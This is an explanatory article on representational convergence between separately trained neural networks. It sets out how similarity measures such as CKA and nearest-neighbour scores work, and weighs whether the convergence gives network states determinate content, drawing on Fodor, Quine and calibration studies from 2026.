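# Representational convergence as evidence for determinate content in neural networks

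## What is the argument from convergence to determinate content?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the similarities and differences among the same items in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger or more capable. A network trained only on photographs may place dogs close to wolves and far from lorries, and a network trained only on text may place descriptions of them in much the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier reports of convergence, added their own experiments on image and language models, and proposed that the networks converge because they are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are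 like the shadows, and the networks recover something of the reality that produces them.

The finding seems to bear on a long-standing dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether physical facts about a brain or a machine could ever give its internal states determinate content. The content of a state is what it represents, and hence what would make it correct or mistaken. That content is determinate if there is a fact that the state represents one thing, such as dogs, and not some rival, such as dogs and dog-like foxes, or photographs of dogs. If networks trained on quite different data still arrange items in the same way, this may seem to show that the world fixes what their states represent.

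### How two networks can be compared at all

A neural network is a chain of layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values, a text as numbers that stand for its words or pieces of words. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights. Each layer thus turns the input into a list of numbers, one per unit, which machine-learning researchers call the input's representation or embedding. This list can be pictured as a point in space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, picture brain activity this way, with each neuron as an axis and the pattern of activity that an object evokes as a point.

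Comparing two networks unit by unit fails because training starts from random weights, so the seventeenth unit of one network need not correspond to the seventeenth unit of another. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) treats this as the central obstacle to analysing hidden layers. Swapping two units and their outgoing weights even yields a network that computes exactly the same function with its coordinates in a different order. The two networks may also have different numbers of units.

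Rotating a layer's activation space changes the coordinates of items but not the distances between them. Suppose a layer with two units puts a dog at (3, 0) and a wolf at (0, 4), which are a distance of 5 apart. If the whole plane is rotated by ninety degrees, the points move to (0, 3) and (−4, 0). Every coordinate has changed, but the distance is still 5. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a good measure should ignore reordering, rotation and uniform changes of scale for this reason.

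Kornblith and colleagues also argue that a similarity measure should not ignore uneven stretching. Stretching the first axis tenfold moves the dog to (30, 0), about 30 units from the wolf. The next layer can cancel the stretch by shrinking its weights, leaving the network's output unchanged, so it is less obvious why the distance should count as a real feature of the network. They give two reasons. First, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change cannot distinguish any two representations once each has at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Second, training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, is sensitive to scale. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large axes of variation, and so with similar distances. The second reason is empirical, because the distances in a layer depend on how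 training tends to go and not only on the function that the finished network computes.

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had made the same shift from items to relations in 1970, for human minds. They argued that a person's internal state for a square need not be square, but should be more similar to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. They called this a second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among objects and the relations among the internal states for those objects. Shimon Edelman later built a theory of vision on this idea, in which the visual system represents similarities among shapes rather than reconstructing each shape. *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a reply to Edelman, objects that similarity among things "out there" has no clear definition, so the supposed match between world and mind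 is a match between two descriptions.

Shepard and Chipman compared a mind with the world. Work on convergence compares one network with another, and *The topology of representational geometry* applies Shepard and Chipman's term to this comparison too. The difference matters because two networks could match each other perfectly without matching anything else.

### Measuring alignment

The pattern of similarities that a representation induces among a set of items is its similarity structure. Huh and colleagues record it in a kernel, which gives one number for every pair of items:

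$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the vector for item $i$, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For vectors of equal length, a larger inner product means a smaller distance. Alignment here means the degree to which two kernels agree, not the alignment of AI with human values. An image model and a language model take different inputs, so comparing them requires pairs, typically a photograph and its caption. One kernel covers the photographs, the other covers the captions, and the pairs determine which rows of the two tables correspond.

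Huh and colleagues mostly use the mutual nearest-neighbour score. This is the fraction of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all items.

This can be done by hand with five items and $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic easy, each network has a single unit, so every item is a point on a line, and the positions are invented. In the image network, the dog is at 0, the wolf at 1, the horse at 4, the cart at 9 and the car at 11. In the language model, the wolf is at 0, the dog at 4, the horse at 6, the cart at 7 and the car at 15. The horse and the cart are closer together in the language model because horses and carts often appear together in text but don't look much alike.

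| Item | Two nearest, image network | Two nearest, language model | Shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, horse | horse, cart | horse | 0.5 |
| wolf | dog, horse | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| horse | wolf, dog | cart, dog | dog | 0.5 |
| cart | car, horse | horse, dog | horse | 0.5 |
| car | cart, horse | cart, horse | cart, horse | 1 |

The shares add up to 3.5, so the score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The order of the first two neighbours doesn't affect the score, and any neighbours beyond the second don't either.

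Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and uses all the pairs of items. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe three steps: record the pattern of activity for each item, compute a matrix of the dissimilarities between every pair of patterns, and correlate the matrices of the two systems. The last step often uses a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs from most to least similar. Because RSA compares the matrices, researchers don't need to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit. The five items above make ten pairs, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ten distances is 0.45.

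Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses the whole structure. It first centres each kernel, which removes the effect of the average position of the items, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

where $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ are the centred kernels and the sums run over all their entries. The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a simpler way to think of it: treat each centred kernel as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. It runs from 0 to 1. For the five items it comes to 0.74.

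The three measures give 0.7, 0.45 and 0.74 on the same small data set, but these numbers are not on a common scale. If the language model's labels were shuffled at random, the mutual nearest-neighbour score would still average $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here, while the rank correlation would average 0 and CKA 0.25. The nearest-neighbour score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 above chance. With ten neighbours and about a thousand items, roughly the setting that Huh and colleagues chose, shuffled labels would give only about 0.01, so a score well below 0.7 can be stronger evidence of similarity in that setting than 0.7 is here.

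The choice of measure also depends on which similarities one thinks matter. Huh and colleagues prefer to compare neighbours because the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth getting right. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a high score then shows only that the networks place the same things near each other. Their overall layouts could still differ.

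### Representation with and without the possibility of error

So far, this report has used "representation" in the engineering sense, to mean the vector that a network computes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage but contrast it with a more demanding one in philosophy. In the philosophical sense, a state that represents a feature of the world must not only vary with that feature but also stand for it in a way that can be wrong.

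The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difference with an example. If Colleen's spots mean that she has measles, then she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false. Thoughts can also be false, and a theory of content has to explain how a physical state could be false.

A vector in the engineering sense cannot by itself be right or wrong. An image network given a murky photograph of a horse may compute a vector in the middle of the region where its vectors for photographs of dogs lie. That vector is exactly what those pixels and weights produce, and it is a mistake only if a position in that region means *dog*. Training supplies a standard of error for the network's outputs, since the loss (the number that training reduces) measures how far an output falls from its target. The claim that the loss also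 gives an intermediate vector something to be wrong about needs a further argument.

### Two ways for content to be indeterminate

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984 and called it the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, then a state X that is caused by dogs means *dog*. But a horse in poor light can also cause X. We would like to call this an error, but the simple causal view gives us no grounds to do so, because X might equally well mean *dog-or-horse-in-poor-light*, which is true of the horse. Any other apparent mistake can be explained away in the same manner.

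A natural fix is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open why X means *dog* and not *dog-in-good-light*. It also notes that even in perfect light, a chain of causes connects the dog to X, including the reflected light and the image on the retina, and X could arguably be about any of them. An image network has a similar chain, from the dog through the camera to a grid of pixel values.

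W. V. O. Quine's problem about reference goes deeper than Fodor's. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses *rabbit*, and the guess passes every test: the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is there and dissents when there is only an owl. A second translator guesses *undetached rabbit part* and passes the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Fodor's rival contents differ over the horse at dusk, which is an error on one and not on the other, but Quine's rivals apply on exactly the same occasions, so observing more rabbits will not decide between them. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the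 right one is hard to find. According to Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument for this reinterprets terms using proxy functions, which replace each object with a stand-in, and the permutation argument against structural theories of content works in a similar way.

If a second speaker says "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions as the first, their agreement doesn't settle whether the word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. Landau and Keren make the parallel point that comparing two networks' kernels can show that they organise their inputs alike, but cannot by itself explain why a state in either network has one content rather than another. Anyone who argues from convergence to content must therefore explain why the networks converge and how that reason bears on content.

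### The argument and its premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Separately trained models converge in similarity structure.
2. The best explanation of this convergence is that the models track the same properties of the world.
3. If a state has its place in a similarity structure because the model tracks a certain property of the world, then the state represents that property.

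Conclusion: the internal states of converging models have determinate contents, namely the properties that the models track.

This argument is a reconstruction. Huh and colleagues defend the first premise and something close to the second, but they do not offer a theory of content. They suggest that a language model would gain "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without training on images paired with text. Turning that suggestion into a claim about what the model's states represent would require Premise 3 or something like it.

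The argument draws most of its appeal from convergence between models trained on different kinds of data. An image network responds to pixel values and a language model to strings of text, so the two share no nearby causes. If both still arrive at the same structure, it seems that the common source must lie further back in the causal chain, with the dogs themselves. Convergence would then rule out the nearby causes that Fodor's problem leaves as candidates for the content, which most simple causal theories cannot do.

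Premise 1 requires alignment scores to exceed what unrelated networks would produce and to rise as models become larger or more capable, since convergence is a trend. The models must also be more independent than two networks that start from different random weights but train on the same images. The rival explanation is that the trend comes from the way alignment is measured. A score depends on the number of items and neighbours, as the toy example showed, and may also depend on the length of the vectors. Larger models tend to have longer vectors, so some of the rise could be a by-product of size.

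Premise 2 is an inference to the best explanation. Huh and colleagues connect it with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories converge because they are getting closer to the truth. On the corresponding world-tracking reading, models converge because their representations are getting closer to the structure of the world. The main competitor is the data-statistics reading, on which convergence shows only that the models have absorbed the same regularities in their training data. Photographers and caption writers share many interests and habits of sorting things, and these also shape both kinds of data. In the idealised mathematical model that Huh and colleagues offer, the two readings are equivalent because every observation corresponds one-to-one to an event in the world, so the statistics of the data are the statistics of the world. But real captions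 leave out most of the scene. Supporting premise 2 therefore requires finding cases in which the structure of the world differs from that of the data, and checking which one the models follow.

The hypothesis is also ambiguous. Landau and Keren note that "a shared statistical model of reality" can be read modestly, as a claim about whatever structure generates the observations, without specifying that structure. Huh and colleagues allow for this reading when they set up their own model, where an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations and need have no further physical meaning. The modest reading is easier to defend, but it offers very little support for premise 3, since a state cannot inherit the content *dog* from an index. The stronger reading supplies real properties, but it is harder to defend because it assumes that the world has a similarity structure of its own for the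 models to match, which the reply to Edelman denied. Convergence may also have other causes. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' shared preference for human-like systems, and the hardware they all have to use, may push models together.

Premise 3 moves from an explanation to a claim about content, and it is the only premise that no measurement of alignment could confirm. It must meet three requirements. First, it must assign contents to single states as well as to the arrangement as a whole. Second, it must pick out one of the several properties that would explain the arrangement equally well. A model that tracks dogs in ordinary photographs also tracks dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the word "because" in the premise does not determine which of these the state inherits as its content. Third, it must allow a state to be wrong about the item that caused it. According to the permutation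 argument, however, one structure may fit many different assignments of content. If so, even perfect convergence with the right explanation would leave the content of each state open. Someone who accepts Quine's conclusion will add that further evidence would not help, because evidence can make *dog* more probable than its rivals only if there is already a fact about which content the state has.

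## What did the first studies of separately trained models find?

The evidence for Premise 1 goes back to about ten years before the platonic representation hypothesis. In the earliest studies, rather than comparing similarity structures, researchers cut networks in two and tested whether the front of one would work with the back of another.

### Swapping parts between networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. They used AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. Joining the halves directly gave an error rate above 99 per cent, because the units of the two networks do not correspond. They then put a linear layer, called a stitching layer, between the halves and trained it to make the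 combination classify correctly. The intact AlexNet gets 43 per cent of images wrong. With a stitching layer, it did no worse when its first layer came from a network trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. When all five of its image-processing layers came from that network, the error rose to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they came from another network trained on ImageNet.

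Huh and colleagues cite this study as a case in which distinct image datasets lead to similar representations. That is fair for the early layers, which respond to generic features such as edges. But the fit was much worse in the deeper layers, which are more relevant to whether two networks share a content like *dog*.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the technique into a measure. Suppose network $A$ supplies the later layers and another network supplies an early representation $r$. The stitching penalty is

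$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) \;-\; \mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of $A$ after layer $\ell$, $s$ ranges over simple stitching layers, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. A penalty near zero means that $r$ can stand in for $A$'s own early layers. They used it to decide between two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" picture, every successful network has its own peculiar internals. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's remark about happy families, successful networks are all alike inside.

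The results favoured the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which successful networks learn similar representations. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels could supply the early layers of a network trained with labels, raising its error by at most about 5 percentage points. An untrained network could not, so the stitching layer that joined the networks could not alone explain the result. Layers from a network trained on more data also improved a weaker network. However, the labelled and unlabelled networks shared an architecture and a set of photographs, so their agreement does little to show whether the world or the data explains it. The measured similarity also depended on the method. For a smaller pair of networks, the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 per cent, while centred kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers.

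A low penalty can also be misleading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a late layer of one small network could replace a much earlier layer of another with little loss of accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer produces an input that differs from what the later layers normally receive but leads to the same answers. If so, two networks can pass the stitching test without sharing a similarity structure.

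Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, connected networks without a trained stitching layer. They chose a set of reference items, called anchors, and described every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor. An item at (3, 4) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotating the item and anchors together doesn't change those numbers. If two networks differ only by a rotation, a classifier trained on one network's descriptions should work unchanged on the other's.

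They tried this across languages, with a classifier that had learned to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones in English. It scored 90 out of 100 on English reviews. When separate language models encoded reviews in Spanish, French and Japanese, the same classifier scored 83, 78 and 66. With raw vectors instead of similarities to anchors, these scores fell to between 44 and 54, about as good as guessing. The models had trained on text in different languages, so they were more independent than the networks that Bansal and colleagues compared. But the anchors were English reviews paired with their translations, so the experimenters supplied part of the correspondence.

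Single units can match as well. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight image models, some of which classify images and some of which generate them. The method correlates the activity of every unit in one model with every unit in another over 1,600 generated images, and keeps the pairs in which each unit is among the other's five best matches. About fifty shared concepts typically emerged for each dataset, including heads, hands, contours and shading. In one picture of a dog whose tongue was hidden, matched units in two models both responded where the tongue would normally be. *Rosetta Neurons* mentions this as a sign that the method may pick up spurious correlations. It is also a real example of Fodor's problem, because the units would match whether they represent tongues and are wrong here, or represent the place where tongues usually are and are right.

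The method failed on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since reported matched units between diffusion models and image encoders, and among language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### From pictures to words

These comparisons stay within images or within text. The argument from convergence depends more on studies that connect image models with language models.

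Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained a single linear layer to turn the output of an image model into input for GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, without changing either model. GPT-J could then describe pictures about as well as systems that also retrained the image model or parts of the language model. CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, and a network trained on labelled pictures both worked well as the image model. BEIT, trained on pictures alone, conveyed properties such as whether an animal is large or small as well as the other two did, but was worse at conveying exact categories, such as hippo or elephant. So the structure that an image model trained without words shares with a language model may be coarser than our everyday categories. The linear layer still had to learn the mapping from a large set of captioned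 images.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, set a stricter test. They averaged an image model's vectors over many pictures of a thing and a language model's vectors over many sentences that mention it. They used some of these pairs to find the rotation that best maps the picture vectors onto the word vectors. Because a rotation preserves distances, it can succeed on new items only if the two arrangements already have similar shapes. They then applied the rotation to held-out items and looked for the right word among 79,059 candidates. In the best combinations of the fourteen image and fourteen language models, the right word was among the hundred nearest about 64 per cent of the time. This fell to about 0.1 per cent when they shuffled the words, and to 0.6 per cent when they described words only by their length and frequency. Larger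 language models generally did better.

This is strong evidence of some shared structure, although a hundred neighbours is a lenient target. The list for one kind of palm tree contains "palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo", "palisades" and "palatinate", which resemble "palm" in spelling rather than meaning. Li and colleagues argue that the models must agree because they both model the world, since "the only common source of bias is the world". They claim that the data are independent only for image models trained without supervision. However, their best results came from networks trained to sort pictures into labelled categories, and the one family trained without labels came last. Human labels are a second common source of bias, and they seem to have improved the results.

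### The experiments of Huh and colleagues

Huh and colleagues designed their own tests mainly to find out whether alignment grows as models get better.

They first compared how 78 image models represented 1,000 photographs from Places-365, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. They measured each model's competence by how many of 19 other classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. The models that solved the most tasks were the most aligned with one another, while the representations of weak models varied more. Other measures of alignment mostly gave similar rankings.

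However, 60 of the 78 models were networks of one general design (ResNets) trained with contrastive methods, which teach a network to tell related inputs from unrelated ones. These 60 were trained on dozens of image collections, some of which consisted of artificial images. A model trained on artificial images might well do badly on the tasks and also arrange real photographs in an unusual way. Part of the trend may therefore reflect what the models were trained on rather than how capable they were.

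To compare language and vision, the researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to image models and the images' captions to language models, again using k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image models had learned in several ways, including with labels, with captions and from images alone. Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted ordinary web text. Better image models also aligned better with language models. CLIP, which had trained on captions, aligned more closely than the others, but this advantage shrank after further training on image classification.

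The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that an image and its caption shared on average about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is far above the chance level of about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of "major differences left to explain". For Premise 1, the rise in scores matters more than their level, but a conclusion about the content of particular states would need more than this. If a dog photograph and its caption have mostly different neighbours, it is hard to say that dogs have the same place in both models.

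Several choices affected the result. The first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data, and the trend between language and vision became clearer when the researchers compared fewer nearest neighbours. This fits the idea that models agree about close neighbours but not about the overall layout. The researchers also settled on their main measure after seeing another perform poorly, which is a reason to want an independent check. To get one vector for a caption, they averaged over all its tokens, because using only the last token gave no strong signal of alignment. They also compared many pairs of layers and reported the highest score, a practice that later researchers examined when they repeated the measurements.

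Next they tested whether language models that align more closely with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, also do better on other tasks. The tasks were HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As alignment increased, HellaSwag scores rose linearly, while GSM8K scores stayed low and then climbed steeply. They take this as support for the view that models are approaching a more accurate representation of reality. The support is weak, because we would expect stronger language models to do better on both tests and, given the previous result, to align better too, so the correlation does not show that alignment itself contributes to reasoning.

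In the last experiment, a language model shortened very detailed image descriptions into captions of different lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment, which suggests that alignment falls below 1 partly because a short caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. But the model was instructed to include as much "salient visual information" as would fit, so the longer captions also contained more of what people notice in pictures. The experiment therefore can't show whether alignment rose because the captions described the world more fully or because they recorded more of what people attend to.

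### What the hypothesis adds to the measurements

All of these tests compare models with each other, not with the world. Huh and colleagues go further with the platonic representation hypothesis. They predict that the trend will continue towards an endpoint as models, data and the range of tasks grow. They propose that this endpoint is a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events that produce the data, meaning roughly which events tend to occur together and how often. They relate this to the Anna Karenina picture, in which successful networks are alike, but their hypothesis also requires that what the networks have in common reflects reality. The stitching studies bear only on the first claim. For the second, Huh and colleagues rely on a mathematical model of an idealised world and a small study of colour, and they treat agreement between networks and brains as a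 further case of alignment.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis may fail where information exists in only one modality. Examples include the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which no description conveys, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. Models that receive different information cannot end up with identical representations, so they suggest a weaker version in which alignment is limited by each model's capacity and by how much information the two inputs share. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. A low alignment score could mean that the models fail to converge or that their inputs had little in common, and distinguishing the two requires an independent estimate of the shared information.

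They also restrict the claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts "detached from reality". They have not yet seen the same kind of convergence in robotics as in images and text. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to measure alignment, which is important because the trend depended heavily on the measure.

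### How researchers received it

In January 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* quoted Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, as saying that half the community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong". Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, doubted that any simple explanation could cover systems with a trillion parameters.

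Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He pointed out that the images and captions in the Wikipedia data contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what we encounter is hard to translate into another form, which is why people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. His objection is consistent with the caption experiment, which also suggests that alignment depends on how much the paired inputs have in common. If he is right, the alignment score of 0.16 was itself measured on favourable data.

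Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models at the University of Chicago, raised a related worry about relying on one dataset, because nobody knows what a more unusual one would show. Isola accepted that the issue is unsettled, but said he finds the cases of convergence more compelling than the cases without it, because science looks for universals. That preference is a sensible way to choose what to study but a poor way to assess Premise 1, because the premise is a general claim about separately trained models and cases in which they fail to converge count against it.

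## Does the convergence survive stricter measurement?

The evidence that stronger language models align better with image models came from a test on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. The test compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. In 2026 four research groups varied these choices. They agree that image and language models share some structure, but disagree about what kind and whether the newest models share more of it than older ones.

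### How size alone can raise a score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons a larger model can score higher without being more similar to the model it is compared with: its width (the number of units in a layer) and its depth (the number of layers).

Suppose that the vectors of two models have nothing to do with each other. CKA depends on how each unit in one model varies together with each unit in the other across the items. The true covariances are all zero, but in a sample of $n$ items each estimate misses zero by a little. CKA squares these errors, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. If all units vary independently with a variance of 1, the expected total is

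$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{C}\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $\tilde{C}$ is the table of estimated covariances, the double bars with the subscript $F$ and the square mean the sum of its squared entries, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the two layers. CKA divides this total by one term for each model, and each term grows only with the square root of the width. For two layers of width $d$, this leaves a chance score of about $d/n$, as long as $d$ is much smaller than $n$. With 100 units and 1,000 items it is about 0.1. The five-item example had one unit per network, so its chance score was 1/4, which is why shuffled labels gave an average CKA of 0.25.

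Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, under the same kind of assumptions, CKA approaches 1 as width grows while the number of items stays fixed, so two models with a true CKA of 0.25 could score close to 1. This happens because a few random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles only itself in both models, which makes the two kernels nearly the same. Units in real networks don't vary independently, so the researchers also checked trained image models. They compared models from the same family on the same 1,024 pictures, and the chance level they had to correct for rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88).

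The mutual nearest-neighbour score does not have this problem, because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, is the same for models of any width. RSA also stayed near zero when Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models.

Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond. Researchers therefore compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, while models with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920. If $M$ is the number of layer pairs, the expected best score of two unrelated models is at most

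$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how widely chance scores spread, and $C$ is a constant. This bound grows slowly: going from 100 layer pairs to 10,000 multiplies the second term by only about 1.4. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up, and they push scores in the direction that the platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

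### Calibration against shuffled captions

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with the scores the same two models get when the captions no longer match the pictures. The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture has a random one. Apply the same shuffle to all layers of the language model, recompute every pair of layers and again keep the highest value.
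3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 200.
4. Sort all these values together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and take the one 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Rescale the observed score:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Shuffling breaks the match between pictures and captions but leaves each model's kernel and number of layers unchanged. The shuffled scores therefore include the inflation from width and depth but no real agreement. A calibrated score of 0 means the models' similarity was no higher than the threshold, and perfect similarity still scores 1.

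Calibration can reverse which pair of models looks more similar. If two large models have a CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60, and two small models have a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, the large pair has the higher raw score, but its calibrated score is 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the small pair. Calibration also has to take the maximum over pairs of layers again after every shuffle, because in simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still gave inflated scores.

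Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to Huh and colleagues' comparison, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures. They used three families of language models and five of image models, which gave 204 pairs. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of pictures to eight times that number. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
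|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues also computed Procrustes distance for a smaller set of models. This is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points as closely as possible onto the other, and like CKA, it depends on the whole layout. They conclude that convergence in such global measures "largely disappears". "Largely" is accurate, because a correlation of 0.45 is about half of the original one and only the corrected form of CKA drops to zero. Calibration removes most of the evidence that global agreement grows, but the agreement itself remains, since all 204 pairs still did significantly better than shuffled captions on both global and local measures.

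This does less damage to Huh and colleagues than it may seem, because their case rested on the nearest-neighbour score, which calibration barely changes.

However, Gröger and colleagues also used a form of CKA that counts only items that are very close together and takes into account how close they are. After calibration, this measure showed no alignment. Items increasingly have the same neighbours across models, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore revised the claim to say that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*. It is weaker than the platonic claim, since two models with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

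The same pattern appeared in comparisons between language models and models trained on video. CKA showed no trend after calibration. Agreement about neighbours rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest of the four video models.

### How local are ten neighbours in a thousand?

Gröger and colleagues kept the collection of 1,024 pictures, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) changed its size. The 2026 team includes Alexei Efros, who had told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia data favoured the hypothesis.

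The gallery is the set of items from which a model can draw neighbours. In a small gallery, two models may pick the same neighbour only because there is nothing better. Given a photograph of a car, for example, both may pick the only other car. In a larger gallery, the image model may find a car in the same pose, and the language model may find a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are better than before, but the models no longer agree.

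Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but enlarged the gallery, first to a million pairs from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They removed near-duplicates, which would inflate the scores. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbours among 15 million items is less than one in a million. But the matches they inspected in the large galleries were mostly near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

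To check whether a larger gallery makes the test harder for any two models, Koepke and colleagues also ran it on models of the same modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of items at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35 to 45 per cent. Both comparisons favour agreement because each pair comes from one family. DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which do not share a training recipe, agreed less. Still, no same-modality score fell by more than half as the gallery grew, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold.

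Several other explanations for the drop also failed. Choosing the best layers afresh at each gallery size did not remove it, and neither did using other image and language models. Gemini, a model that takes both images and text, then wrote a description of about 500 words for nearly every picture in the gallery of a million. These richer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

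The scores stayed level when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the gallery. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a gallery of 1,024 items, so the equivalent in a gallery of a million is about 10,000. At that setting, image and language models agreed about as well as they had in the small gallery. Stronger language models were clearly more aligned with DINOv2 in the small gallery. In the gallery of a million, this trend disappeared with ten neighbours and came back with 10,000.

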